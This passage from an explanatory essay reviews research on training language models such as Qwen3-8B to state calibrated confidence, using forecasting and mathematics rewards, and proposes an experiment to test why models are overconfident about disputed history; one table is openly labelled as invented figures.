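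Chandak and colleagues used more varied questions. A language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles, and most of the answers were names of people or places. Another model removed questions that were unclear or gave away the answer, leaving about 52,000 in a dataset called OpenForesight. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on this dataset and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to produce OpenForecaster8B.

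They had to choose the reward carefully. If the model states confidence $q$ in its answer, a reward based on the Brier score gives it $2q - q^2$ when the answer is right and $-q^2$ when it is wrong. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

The average score is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right, but that score is only $p^2$. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero the model gets for writing "Unknown" with zero confidence. The model trained this way wrote "Unknown" on about 40% of questions. Adding one point for each right answer raised the average score of the same guess to 0.11 without changing the best confidence to state. The share of "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved while calibration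 stayed good.

These experiments show that training on outcomes can correct overconfidence about the future, but not that missing outcomes make ordinary models more overconfident about disputed history. Before the training, Qwen3-32B was badly calibrated on forecasts too. A difference would appear only if companies trained their assistants on resolved forecasts, and they publish little about whether they do. Companies could also use settled history for this kind of training because its questions have known answers, so the shortage of labels affects only the disputed parts of the past.

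### Whether better calibration carries over

The lack of answers for historical disputes would matter less if models could learn calibration on one subject and use it on others. Some evidence suggests they can. Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster8B, whose extra training used only forecasts, was better calibrated than the original model on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA-Diamond (a set of very difficult science questions).

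Wu and colleagues trained the small Qwen3 model on mathematics again, this time with the same Brier-based reward. The model had to solve each problem and state its confidence in the answer. They then tested it on SimpleQA without further training. The calibration errors here come from a smoothed version of the usual measure, and the ranking column gives the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

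| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 6.2% | 0.82 | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, calibrated on mathematics | 5.8% | 0.46 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 84% |

The small model's error fell by almost half, to about the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If nearly all of its error was overconfidence, which seems likely with so few right answers, its average confidence fell from about 88% to about 52%. It was still right only 6% of the time, so it was less overconfident but still far from calibrated.

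The ranking column suggests that the training did more than make the model state lower numbers for everything. Lowering every number by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, but the ranking improved from 56% to 70%. The model seems to have learned something about telling questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and used it on a subject that the training hadn't covered.

The training method matters too. Wu and colleagues also gave the model a different confidence threshold for each problem and penalized errors based on it, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. The model learned to abstain more often but hardly adjusted to the threshold. In another version, they measured confidence using the reward predicted by a separate part of the training system. This gave the lowest calibration error on the hardest mathematics problems (0.06) but a much higher error on SimpleQA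 (0.67), so good calibration in one subject doesn't guarantee good calibration in another.

Chandak and colleagues found that training on 20,000 yes-or-no forecasting questions hardly improved the model's probabilities on open questions, while training on 20,000 open questions didn't improve its performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on a mixture worked better across the two formats. Because the gains from one format transferred so poorly to the other, even among forecasts, there is reason to be cautious about any claim that a model has learned calibration as a general skill.

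Results on coherence, which a tester can check without knowing the outcome, are also mixed. Training cut one measure of contradictions in long-term forecasts by 44%, according to the paper's summary of its results, but the overall reduction in its detailed table is 15%. The model's probabilities became more coherent when one event implied another, but less coherent for an event and its opposite. The same check would work on historical disputes, but nobody seems to have tried it.

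### Why disputed causes are a harder test

Every test so far of whether calibration training transfers has used questions with known answers. For disputed causes, researchers could compare a model's probabilities with those of specialists, both before and after the model's calibration training, but no study seems to have done this.

The skill may also not transfer. On SimpleQA, a model's uncertainty usually comes from a lack of information. The name in the question may be rare, and the model's answers may change from one attempt to the next. On the causes of the First World War, its training data includes thousands of accounts, and it can write a fluent case for any of them. To state a sensible probability, it has to account for disagreement among well-informed people or for evidence that can't settle the question. A model could detect when it lacks information and still fail to do this.

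Training on forecasts seems more promising here than training on mathematics, because forecasters, like historians, often have plenty of relevant information that points in different directions. But this training rewards a model for predicting what happens next, and historical sources may mislead it in other ways. For instance, the winners of a war may have written most of the surviving accounts. Calibration might well carry over to some disputes about facts but not to disputes about causes.

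### A comparison that could separate the causes

A tester could separate the three explanations by giving the same model, at different stages of training, matched sets of questions about the future, settled history and disputed history. Qwen3-8B would suit this well because its developer, Alibaba, has released the base and post-trained versions, and Chandak and colleagues have released OpenForecaster8B, which they trained from the post-trained one. Suppose the three versions were overconfident by the following invented amounts, in percentage points.

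| Version | Forecasts | Settled history | Disputed history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +2 | +2 | +11 |
| Post-trained | +14 | +14 | +25 |
| Post-trained, then trained on forecasts | +5 | +7 | +22 |

In this example, the base model is already 9 points more overconfident about disputed history than about settled history, which would suggest that the gap comes from the training text. Post-training adds 12 points to forecasts and 14 to disputed history, so it causes most of the overconfidence in both but little of the difference between the two. Training on forecasts then removes 9 points from forecasts, 7 from settled history and only 3 from disputed history. This would suggest that models have to be trained with feedback on disputed history as well.

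If the base model were equally calibrated on all three sets and the difference appeared only after post-training, the pretraining text would be an unlikely cause. If training on forecasts improved calibration equally on all three sets, the lack of outcomes for historical disputes would matter much less than it seems to.

Base models are poor at stating percentages and the chat template has its own effect, so the tester would have to give every version the same plain prompt and read the probabilities of the possible answers. But OpenForecaster8B learned to state a probability after reasoning, and this method could miss some of its improvement, so the tester should also collect stated probabilities from the two post-trained versions. Training another copy of the model on the same forecasts with a reward for accuracy alone would help show whether any improvement came from scoring its probabilities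 and not just from more training.

Researchers would still need to score the disputed questions against new evidence or specialists' probabilities, and allow for differences in difficulty. A gap in the base model also wouldn't prove that the settled tone of historical writing was responsible, since the texts might favour one side. To test the effect of tone, researchers could further train two copies of a base model on the same historical accounts, written firmly for one copy and with appropriate hedges for the other. If only the first copy became more confident about disputed questions, while both stayed equally confident about settled facts, that would be direct evidence that the way people write about the past makes models overconfident about it.
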